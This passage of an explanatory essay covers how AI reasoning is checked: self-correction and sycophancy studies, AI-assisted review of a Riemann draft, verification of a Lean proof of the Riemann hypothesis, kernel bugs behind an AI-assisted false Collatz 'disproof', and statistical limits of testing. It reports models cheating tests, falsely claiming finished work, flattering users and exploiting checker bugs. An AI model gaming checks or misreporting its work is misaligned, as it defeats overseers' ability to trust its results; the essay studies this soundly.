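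The study counts a response as correct if its final answer is right, so a checker that correctly rejects a bad argument for a right answer is counted as raising a false alarm. The models are also old and mostly small. Still, the finding about strong writers is a reason not to reuse a miss rate after the writer improves, even if the checker and the problems stay the same.

### Can a model correct itself?

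In 2023, language models seemed unable to correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, and it got 191 right. They then told it to review its answers, find problems with them and answer again. Its score fell to 183, and to 178 after another round. Earlier work had reported gains from self-correction, but in several cases the researchers had decided when the model should stop revising by using the answer key, which a user who needs the model's answer would not have.

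A high starting score makes this test difficult. If a model began with 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, then fixed a third of its errors and spoiled 2% of its correct answers, it would gain three right answers and lose about four. The request also implied that there were problems to find.

The claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark. Before training, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Huang and Yang's pipeline also improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results without extra training, although the model graded its own work.

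Models may still correct their own mistakes less often than those of others. For *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put identical errors either in a model's own partial answer or in a message from the user. The 14 open models he tested, none of them trained for long reasoning, often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own answer. He measured an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so in most cases the models could recognise the mistake but didn't check for it without a prompt.

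*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, would judge that their own output met the instructions they had been given. In one test, each model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately bad explanation and later assessed the explanation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, which is no better than guessing. A low score could mean that the model failed to spot a bad explanation or that it failed to write one.

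Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models, whose second look at an answer agreed more with their first, reproduced more of the mistakes in a set of medical mistakes that physicians had validated, even after allowing for differences in benchmark performance. A model that has misunderstood a concept will apply the same misunderstanding when it reviews its answer, so the review will agree with the answer. The study covered ten models and one clinical dataset, so the pattern could be particular to medicine. It is still enough to rule out treating self-agreement as a sign of reliability by default.

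### Favouritism and wording

When a model compares its own work with another's, it often prefers its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to better recognise their own writing, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it favoured its own writing.

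Summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summary might be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues therefore used mathematics, factual questions and code, whose answers can be checked. Strong models preferred their own answers, and much of this preference was justified because those answers were more often correct. When strong models were wrong, however, they favoured their own answers more than weak models did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this unjustified preference. Using a checker from another model family may also help. Zhou and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found such checkers particularly effective.

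The wording of a request can also change the verdict. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were warmer when the user claimed to like the text and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers questioned correct answers, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The order in which answers appear can matter too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order of each pair. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases.

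Those assistants are now three years old, but newer models have the same weakness. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false theorem 29% of the time. Asking a model to "find the error in this proof" has the opposite effect, making it more likely to invent one. A user who suspects that the wording is influencing the verdict can ask the model once to defend the proof and once to attack it, then see whether either answer makes a specific claim that holds up when checked.

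### People with a model's help

A model that misses errors and invents others may still be useful to people who check what it reports. Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model than when they worked unaided.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just discovered it. They then trained a model called CriticGPT on these examples. It caught more bugs than contractors hired to review the code, and on mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone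 and reported fewer that didn't exist.

In this experiment, the person mainly helped by removing false alarms. This works as long as checking an objection takes much less effort than finding the fault. That is usually true of code that someone can run, but less obviously true of a research proof, where a specialist may need a day to decide whether an alleged gap is real.

The second reader doesn't have to be an expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some solid evidence. Objections to a proof seldom come with evidence that is so easy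 to check.

### Masullo's draft proof

In November 2026, readers using AI models examined a far longer argument than any in these tests. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years trying to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood group. If it is true, a formula for counting prime numbers is about as accurate as mathematicians hope. Masullo was trying to prove a similar result for a family of related functions.

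Masullo worked without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* recounts that Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the manuscript and sending comments for months, and that the two planned about another year of work before showing it to more specialists. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced the Lean proof of the hypothesis. Within hours, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's 940-page draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to examine it.

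A press article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reported that Conrad considered the draft credible and free of major gaps. Masullo, however, said it was in no way fit for submission.

About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added a note saying that several people had contacted him about problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A person would have had to read almost two pages a minute to finish the whole draft in that time.

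Experts have not publicly confirmed any particular one of these problems. Vakil gave no details and declined to comment on whether the proof's strategy is correct. News coverage over the following days repeated his note without naming a specific error. So it is impossible to tell how many of the reports were right, or whether the most serious problem is one Masullo can fix quickly or one that invalidates the proof.

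The draft also had gaps that Masullo knew about. Rzeczpospolita reports that he had left himself a note on page 522 to state and prove the main theorems about the position of the zeros. A model that flagged this would have been correct without telling him anything new. Almost any unfinished 940-page manuscript contains mistakes, so finding "problems" in one barely changes the odds that its approach works. Conrad's favourable opinion and the models' objections could both be right.

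The episode also doesn't give a false alarm rate or a miss rate for anyone. The people who wrote to Vakil may have discarded dozens of bad objections first, and nobody has counted the faults that both they and the models overlooked. The episode does establish that readers with models can work quickly. They had specific complaints to send by the end of the day, while Conrad's reading took months.

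Vakil said the author would have to resolve every reported problem to the mathematical community's satisfaction before anyone could verify the proof, according to *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* noted that this work was still ahead in late November, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that mathematicians were still working through the draft. The manuscript remains unfinished, and experts have neither accepted nor refuted it.

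## What a machine-checked proof leaves unchecked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge published no paper, only Lean code, with 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

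Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any Lean code written by an AI, which Torres summarises:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first must be checked by a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

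### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model offers this proof:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∃ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (even : 2 ∣ n) (big : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, n, ⟨0, fun _ => Or.inr rfl⟩, ⟨n, fun _ => Or.inr rfl⟩, Nat.zero_add n⟩
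```

The theorem looks right, but the definition above it has one wrong symbol. A number is prime only if every divisor is 1 or the number itself, and Lean writes "every" as ∀. The model wrote ∃, which means "some". Every number is a divisor of itself, so this definition counts every number as prime, including 0, and the proof works by writing n as 0 + n. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, as would any other correct kernel. Changing ∃ to ∀ would still leave a mistake, because 1 would count as prime.

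Other mismatches are harder to see. Lean gives every operation a value, so it defines 1/0 as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore mean something different in a few cases, and one of those cases may make the theorem false or trivially true.

Models used to get most formal statements wrong. For *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues had a model translate competition problems into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle, and 25.3% of the translations were perfect. OpenAI's October 2026 release did much better on harder material. Buzzard found mismatches in about 13% of the cases he looked at there, and not all of those were mistranslations.

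People make the same mistakes. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined 488 competition problems that researchers had long used to test AI provers, and found that the formal and informal versions differed in more than half. The paper also tested how often AI systems could read a problem in English, state it in Lean and prove it. Published success rates were 97% for stating problems and 69% for proving them. Multiplying those gives 67% for the whole process, but the best combination of systems managed about 36%. With corrected problems, it reached 70%.

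Alpöge avoided much of this danger by proving a statement that was already in Mathlib:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition leaves out 1 because the true zeta function is infinite there, while Lean has to give it some value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit his proof. They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, where a badly wrong definition of these functions would probably have caused trouble.

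Volunteers read the definitions again in November and agreed that they express the classical hypothesis, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports. They also combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n above 5,040

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that this is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function. Someone who distrusts Lean's definition of that function can read this much simpler statement instead, and rely on Robin's published theorem for the connection.

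### Does the code compile?

Code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled for Andrew Sutherland of MIT, and dozens of other people also recompiled it successfully, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

A Lean file that compiles may still not prove its theorem. Lean only gives a warning when `sorry` stands in for a missing step. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and a file can run its own code while Lean processes it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), which accompanies a much smaller Lean proof, warns that malicious code anywhere in a package can spoil the verification or destroy files.

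The people checking Alpöge's proof guarded against this. Maier reports that they compared the Mathlib files in the archive with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical. They also compiled everything a second time in a sandbox, with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. Both builds produced the same export, a plain record of the definitions and proof terms. The export can't run code, so any tricks in the original files couldn't affect the checkers that read it afterwards.

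### Does it prove that statement?

A file can compile, contain a theorem called `RiemannHypothesis`, and still not prove the hypothesis. Its author might have redefined the zeta function under the same name, or changed what some piece of notation means. Comparator, which Lean's developers launched in June 2026, guards against this by checking that the submitted theorem and the definitions it depends on match a trusted copy of the statement. A second tool, con-leche, has its own comparison mode. Alpöge's proof passed both checks against Mathlib's statement.

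The volunteers also listed the axioms the proof depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. The security company wrote a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's theorem using `native_decide`, a command that runs a calculation in compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Readers of such a proof have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel. The axiom list revealed the problem because it included a fourth axiom.

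| Check | What it examined | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation, twice | All 175,187 files | No errors, identical exports |
| Axiom list | The five main theorems | Three standard axioms only |
| Comparator and con-leche comparisons | Whether those theorems match the trusted statements | Match |
| Replay by Lean's own checker | Each file's proofs | Accepted |
| nanoda, con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean | The proof's individual steps | Accepted |
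| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | The full export | Still running |
| Kernel stages of the official comparator run | The main proof | Still running |

The unfinished runs seem slightly inconsistent with the joint statement, which Torres says reported that Lean's kernel had accepted the export the day before. The communities may have done their own run, separate from those Maier describes. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* also notes that Sutherland's log still listed some full replays as in progress on the afternoon of 22 November. No check had rejected the proof, but some had failed for other reasons. For example, a newer checker could not read the older export format. lean4lean hit a limit on computing steps in five files, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

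The communities certified the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's other four main theorems, which passed the same technical checks, extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that end in 7. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about much broader families of functions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover.

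A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without supporting the written argument in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose October 2026 paper Torres describes, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. If they are right, the written argument could be wrong even if the theorem is true. Alpöge's proof can't have this fault, because he didn't publish a written argument.

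### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to their post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

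The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs:

- Lean lets authors define nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To check one, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the nested part had a phantom parameter, meaning one that its contents never mention, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there.
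- nanoda did check that position. But when an expression picked one component out of a structure, an older version of nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type.

The disproof put an expression of the second kind in the position that Lean's kernel did not check because of the first bug. The old nanoda checked the expression but accepted it. Lean's ordinary front end, which normally prepares definitions for the kernel, would have caught the fault, but the disproof sent its definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel bug could also get past comparator.

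The nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have caught the kernel's bug, because its handling of such types was copied from the kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation".

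Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two bugs were found so close together, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that AI models had recently become good enough to find bugs like this.

Other proof assistants have had similar problems. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) estimates that Rocq, then called Coq, had about one critical bug a year, and people have since used Claude to find more in its kernel. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Isabelle has had such bugs too. HOL Light builds inductive types from simpler principles outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Lean handles inductive types inside its kernel, and the July bug was in that part of the code.

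Repairs have continued since July. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records a fault in how some kernels stored which expressions they had already found to be equal. These kernels looked expressions up by hash, a short numerical fingerprint, so when different expressions had the same hash, a comparison that should have failed could succeed. Developers have also tried to prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes early work on such a proof, which uncovered a soundness bug in the official kernel.

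### What the Collatz case implies for the Riemann proof

Understanding AI claims that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the programs that verified it have unnoticed bugs. This is roughly right about the proof steps, though the formal statement could also have been wrong. The claim is less reassuring since July, when two separately written checkers wrongly accepted the same file.

Multiplying the miss rates of two kernels makes sense only for mistakes that nobody selected, and the Collatz disproof was a carefully constructed file. A model that keeps trying until all the checkers accept will stop at an exploit that fools them as readily as at a real proof. The risk then depends on whether such an exploit exists and whether the model can find it, neither of which can be determined from miss rates.

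Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks, so the kernel is the only safeguard for that code. Authors can have innocent reasons for skipping these checks, such as speed, and doing so is safe if the kernel is sound. But the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof got in by bypassing the front end.

The checkers' versions matter more than their number. The post-mortem advises people who use two kernels to keep both up to date. By November, repaired versions of Lean and nanoda had been available for almost four months. Members of the Lean community helped run the checks, so it would be surprising if the faulty versions had been used. But press accounts of the Riemann checks rarely give the checkers' versions, and the remark about the older export format shows that not everything involved was the latest release. Anyone repeating the work should record the version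 of every tool.

The list also includes fewer independent checkers than it suggests. Maier counts lean4lean among four kernels "written independently of Lean's own", but Lean Kernel Arena's description of lean4lean contradicts this. The names con-leche and con-ron suggest a common origin, and the two checkers decline the same number of tests in a late-November copy of the arena's published results. Of the listed checkers, nanoda is the most clearly independent.

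In the same results, none of these five checkers, which include Lean's official kernel, accepted any of 97 deliberately invalid proofs. That is good, but 97 tests can't establish a very low miss rate. Even if the tests were a random sample of possible faults, a checker that missed 3% of such faults would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. They aren't a random sample, because some were included after a checker failed them. For example, nanoda once accepted the invalid proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, and its developers then fixed the fault.

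A better reason for confidence is that con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. Such a proof covers faults that nobody has thought of, which no set of tests can do. But Gödel's theorem means the proof must assume something at least as strong as the consistency of Lean's own logic. A proof assistant also has to check the proof, and if that was Lean, a bug in Lean's kernel could have affected the result. Even so, a cheat would need to have defeated every part of this chain of checks.

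The proof's size also counts slightly against an exploit. Once an author has a proof of False, the Riemann hypothesis follows in a line, and the other 819,000 theorems and lemmas are unnecessary. But a model might have proved nearly everything legitimately and used an exploit for one lemma it couldn't otherwise prove. Maier quotes Sutherland's view, from Scientific American, that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". That seems about right, given current versions of the checkers.

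### Formal methods outside mathematics

In mathematics, the definitions determine what the objects in a formal statement are. But a bridge, a drug or a computer network exists independently of its formal definition, so a proof about it applies to the real thing only if the definition describes it accurately.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof cannot guarantee how a program will behave when it runs on a computer. A proof can settle how an algorithm behaves, because an algorithm is a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can establish that the machine does what the proof assumes. Several computer scientists wrote to the journal to call the article irresponsible and dangerous, partly because they had never claimed that a proof guarantees the behaviour of hardware.

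In two studies of verified software, verification removed errors from the parts it covered, and the errors that remained were mostly in what the proofs left out or assumed. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs, found by testing compilers on randomly generated programs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had some bugs in its unverified parts, but in its verified middle section the researchers found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. These bugs came from false assumptions, including assumptions about how the surrounding software would behave.

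A machine-checked proof can reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. For example, a car travelling at speed v that slows down at a constant rate a stops after a distance of v²/2a. Suppose an engineer assumes that a is at least 7 metres per second squared, which is reasonable on a dry road. At 20 metres per second the car needs at most 400/14, or 28.6 metres, to stop, so the engineer can prove that a car which starts braking 30 metres from an obstacle will never hit it. On a wet road where a is only 4, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle. Every step of the proof is still valid, but its assumption about a is false on that road.

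Some AI researchers want to use such proofs to control powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. For the threats people worry about most, such as an AI helping to make a biological weapon, nobody has a model of human bodies or societies that is anywhere near accurate enough.

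Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to include uncertainty and the guarantee to be a probability. The engineer could assume only that the brakes manage at least 3, and the proof would cover wet roads as well, but the car would have to start braking almost 67 metres away. A more cautious model makes the proof apply in more situations but makes the system less useful. This is worthwhile for a car or a power grid, where engineers can measure what they need to know. "The AI does no serious harm" is much harder to prove, because someone has to define "harm" mathematically. As with the wrong symbol in the Goldbach example, a mistake in that definition could let an AI produce a valid proof that it is safe in a sense nobody intended. Policy analyses have the same difficulty, since a formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from assumptions about how people will respond to a tax, but can't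 show that they will respond that way.

### A proof that nobody understands

Alpöge doesn't fully understand his own proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that his four-page note relied on a machine-written summary for the parts Claude worked out, and that he warned his account of them "might make zero sense". The code contains no comments. Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but the figure may be unreliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it.

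The general idea builds on work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves. He used polynomials that equal zero to a high multiplicity at chosen points, as x³ does at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge instead uses a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain has to be. There is very little human-readable explanation that is more detailed than this outline but shorter than the 17 million lines.

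The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports a similar complaint from Buzzard, that we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In that case, people already had Wiles's proof to learn from. According to Torres's summary, Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were. He put a readable claimed proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes second, and the Lean-only Riemann proof last.

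A lack of understanding barely weakens the case that the theorem is true, but it removes a useful check. Specialists test claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis against the Davenport–Heilbronn function, which has much in common with the zeta function, including the same kind of symmetry, but has some zeros off the critical line. A sound proof must therefore use some property that this function lacks, and a specialist who understands the argument can check where it does. This test would catch different errors from those a kernel might miss, but it is much harder to apply to millions of lines that nobody can explain from beginning to end.

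Understanding a proof also lets mathematicians reuse it. Knowing only that the Riemann hypothesis is true is enough to remove it as an assumption from thousands of existing theorems, which is a considerable gain, but mathematicians who understand why it is true might be able to extend the argument to the broader families of functions that Alpöge's theorems leave out.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Rubinstein has also published a draft explanation of the methods. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument enormously, and plans to write it up properly. Computational Complexity (2026) had already noted in September that researchers were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before explaining it.

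The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize. IBTimes Australia reports that its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI.

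## Whether a good record on checked work covers unchecked work

People can check Alpöge's proof without knowing how reliable Claude is. But most users of AI systems rely on answers that nobody will check, usually because the answers somebody did check were good. Concluding from those checked answers that the system reasons reliably is an inference from a sample, so there are statistical limits on how much they can support that conclusion.

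### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on a share q of problems. The chance that it gets through n independent problems without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The value of q that makes this chance 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 problems without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, such a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean problems, and a single failure in 300 raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

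The rule works only if the problems are independent and represent the work ahead. If 300 test questions are variations on ten templates, and a model that can do one variation can do them all, the test amounts to ten trials. The limit is then about 26%.

The verdicts also have to be right. If the checker has a miss rate of m, failures show up at a rate of only q(1 − m), and the limit becomes

q < 3 / [n(1 − m)]

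| Checker's miss rate | Upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |

A moderate miss rate does little harm here, provided that m is the miss rate on the failures this system actually makes. If the checker never notices any of those failures, m is 100%, and even a million clean trials set no limit on how often the system fails.

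False alarms cause trouble too. A checker that rejects 10% of sound answers will reject about 30 out of 300 sound answers, and someone has to review them. If the reviewer dismisses a real failure as a false alarm, that failure is missed.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical systems in airliners are supposed to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The rule did not count software faults because, according to the certification guidance, no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence.

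Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what a test would involve. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure:

| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
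| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A clean run long enough for the rule of three would take about three times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. Suppose she starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

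t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a tester has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000, but only a 9% chance that it will run for another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, she would first have to watch a billion. She could manage with less if she had good reason to trust the program beforehand. But if she can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million, she must essentially have believed before she started that the program would run that long without failing.

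Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't establish that unchecked work is reliable. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the rest turn up ever more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair no longer fully applies. Retraining a model to remove an error has the same problem, since it may also change the model in ways nobody intended.

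Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.32 years. AI systems seem to fit this exception because a developer can run thousands of copies on test questions at once, but somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method of deciding which outputs are right. An answer key that is wrong once in 1,000 questions can't support a claim about failures that happen once in a million.

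Few uses of AI reasoning need the reliability of an aircraft, but even modest targets require a lot of checking. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If an expert needs a day to check each answer, that is about 1,200 years of work for one person.

Littlewood and Strigini do allow other kinds of evidence. Engineers can keep a design simple, make only small changes to a trusted one, or prove that it has certain properties, though the proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings. They can also point to earlier products of the same method. If all n of those products succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles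 the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two programs are.

Combining all this evidence helps, but in their view not enough to reach the highest levels of reliability. They advise designing systems so that nobody needs such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability better than one in 10,000 each time it had to act, so designers had to include separate safety mechanisms as well. In 2011 the researchers rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, and complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

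### When the unchecked work is different

Suppose a model has done 300 calculations for a research group without an error, and the group now asks it what the results mean. The 1% limit doesn't cover this task. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a program's failure rate at one site is a poor guide to its rate at another, because people at different sites use it differently.

Checked work is seldom a fair sample, because people check what is easy to check, such as sums, code with tests, and questions with a known answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, call tasks crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy if there are no clear criteria. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because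 the record of checked work will then contain the same errors.

Philosophy has no agreed set of correct answers to check against, and experts have disagreed about its main questions for centuries. Long-range forecasts can eventually be checked, but too late to help someone decide whether to trust them now. A forecaster's 300 good predictions about next month are little evidence that they can predict 2050, and ten-year forecasts take ten years to score. Long-range forecasts also tend to fail together. One unexpected war could spoil a hundred economic forecasts, so a hundred forecasts for the same decade may amount to only a handful of independent trials.

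Difficulty can change how a system behaves as well as how often it succeeds. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A long record on solvable tasks would not have revealed those rates. Someone who gives a model an open problem may unknowingly be giving it an impossible one.

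### Training against a checker

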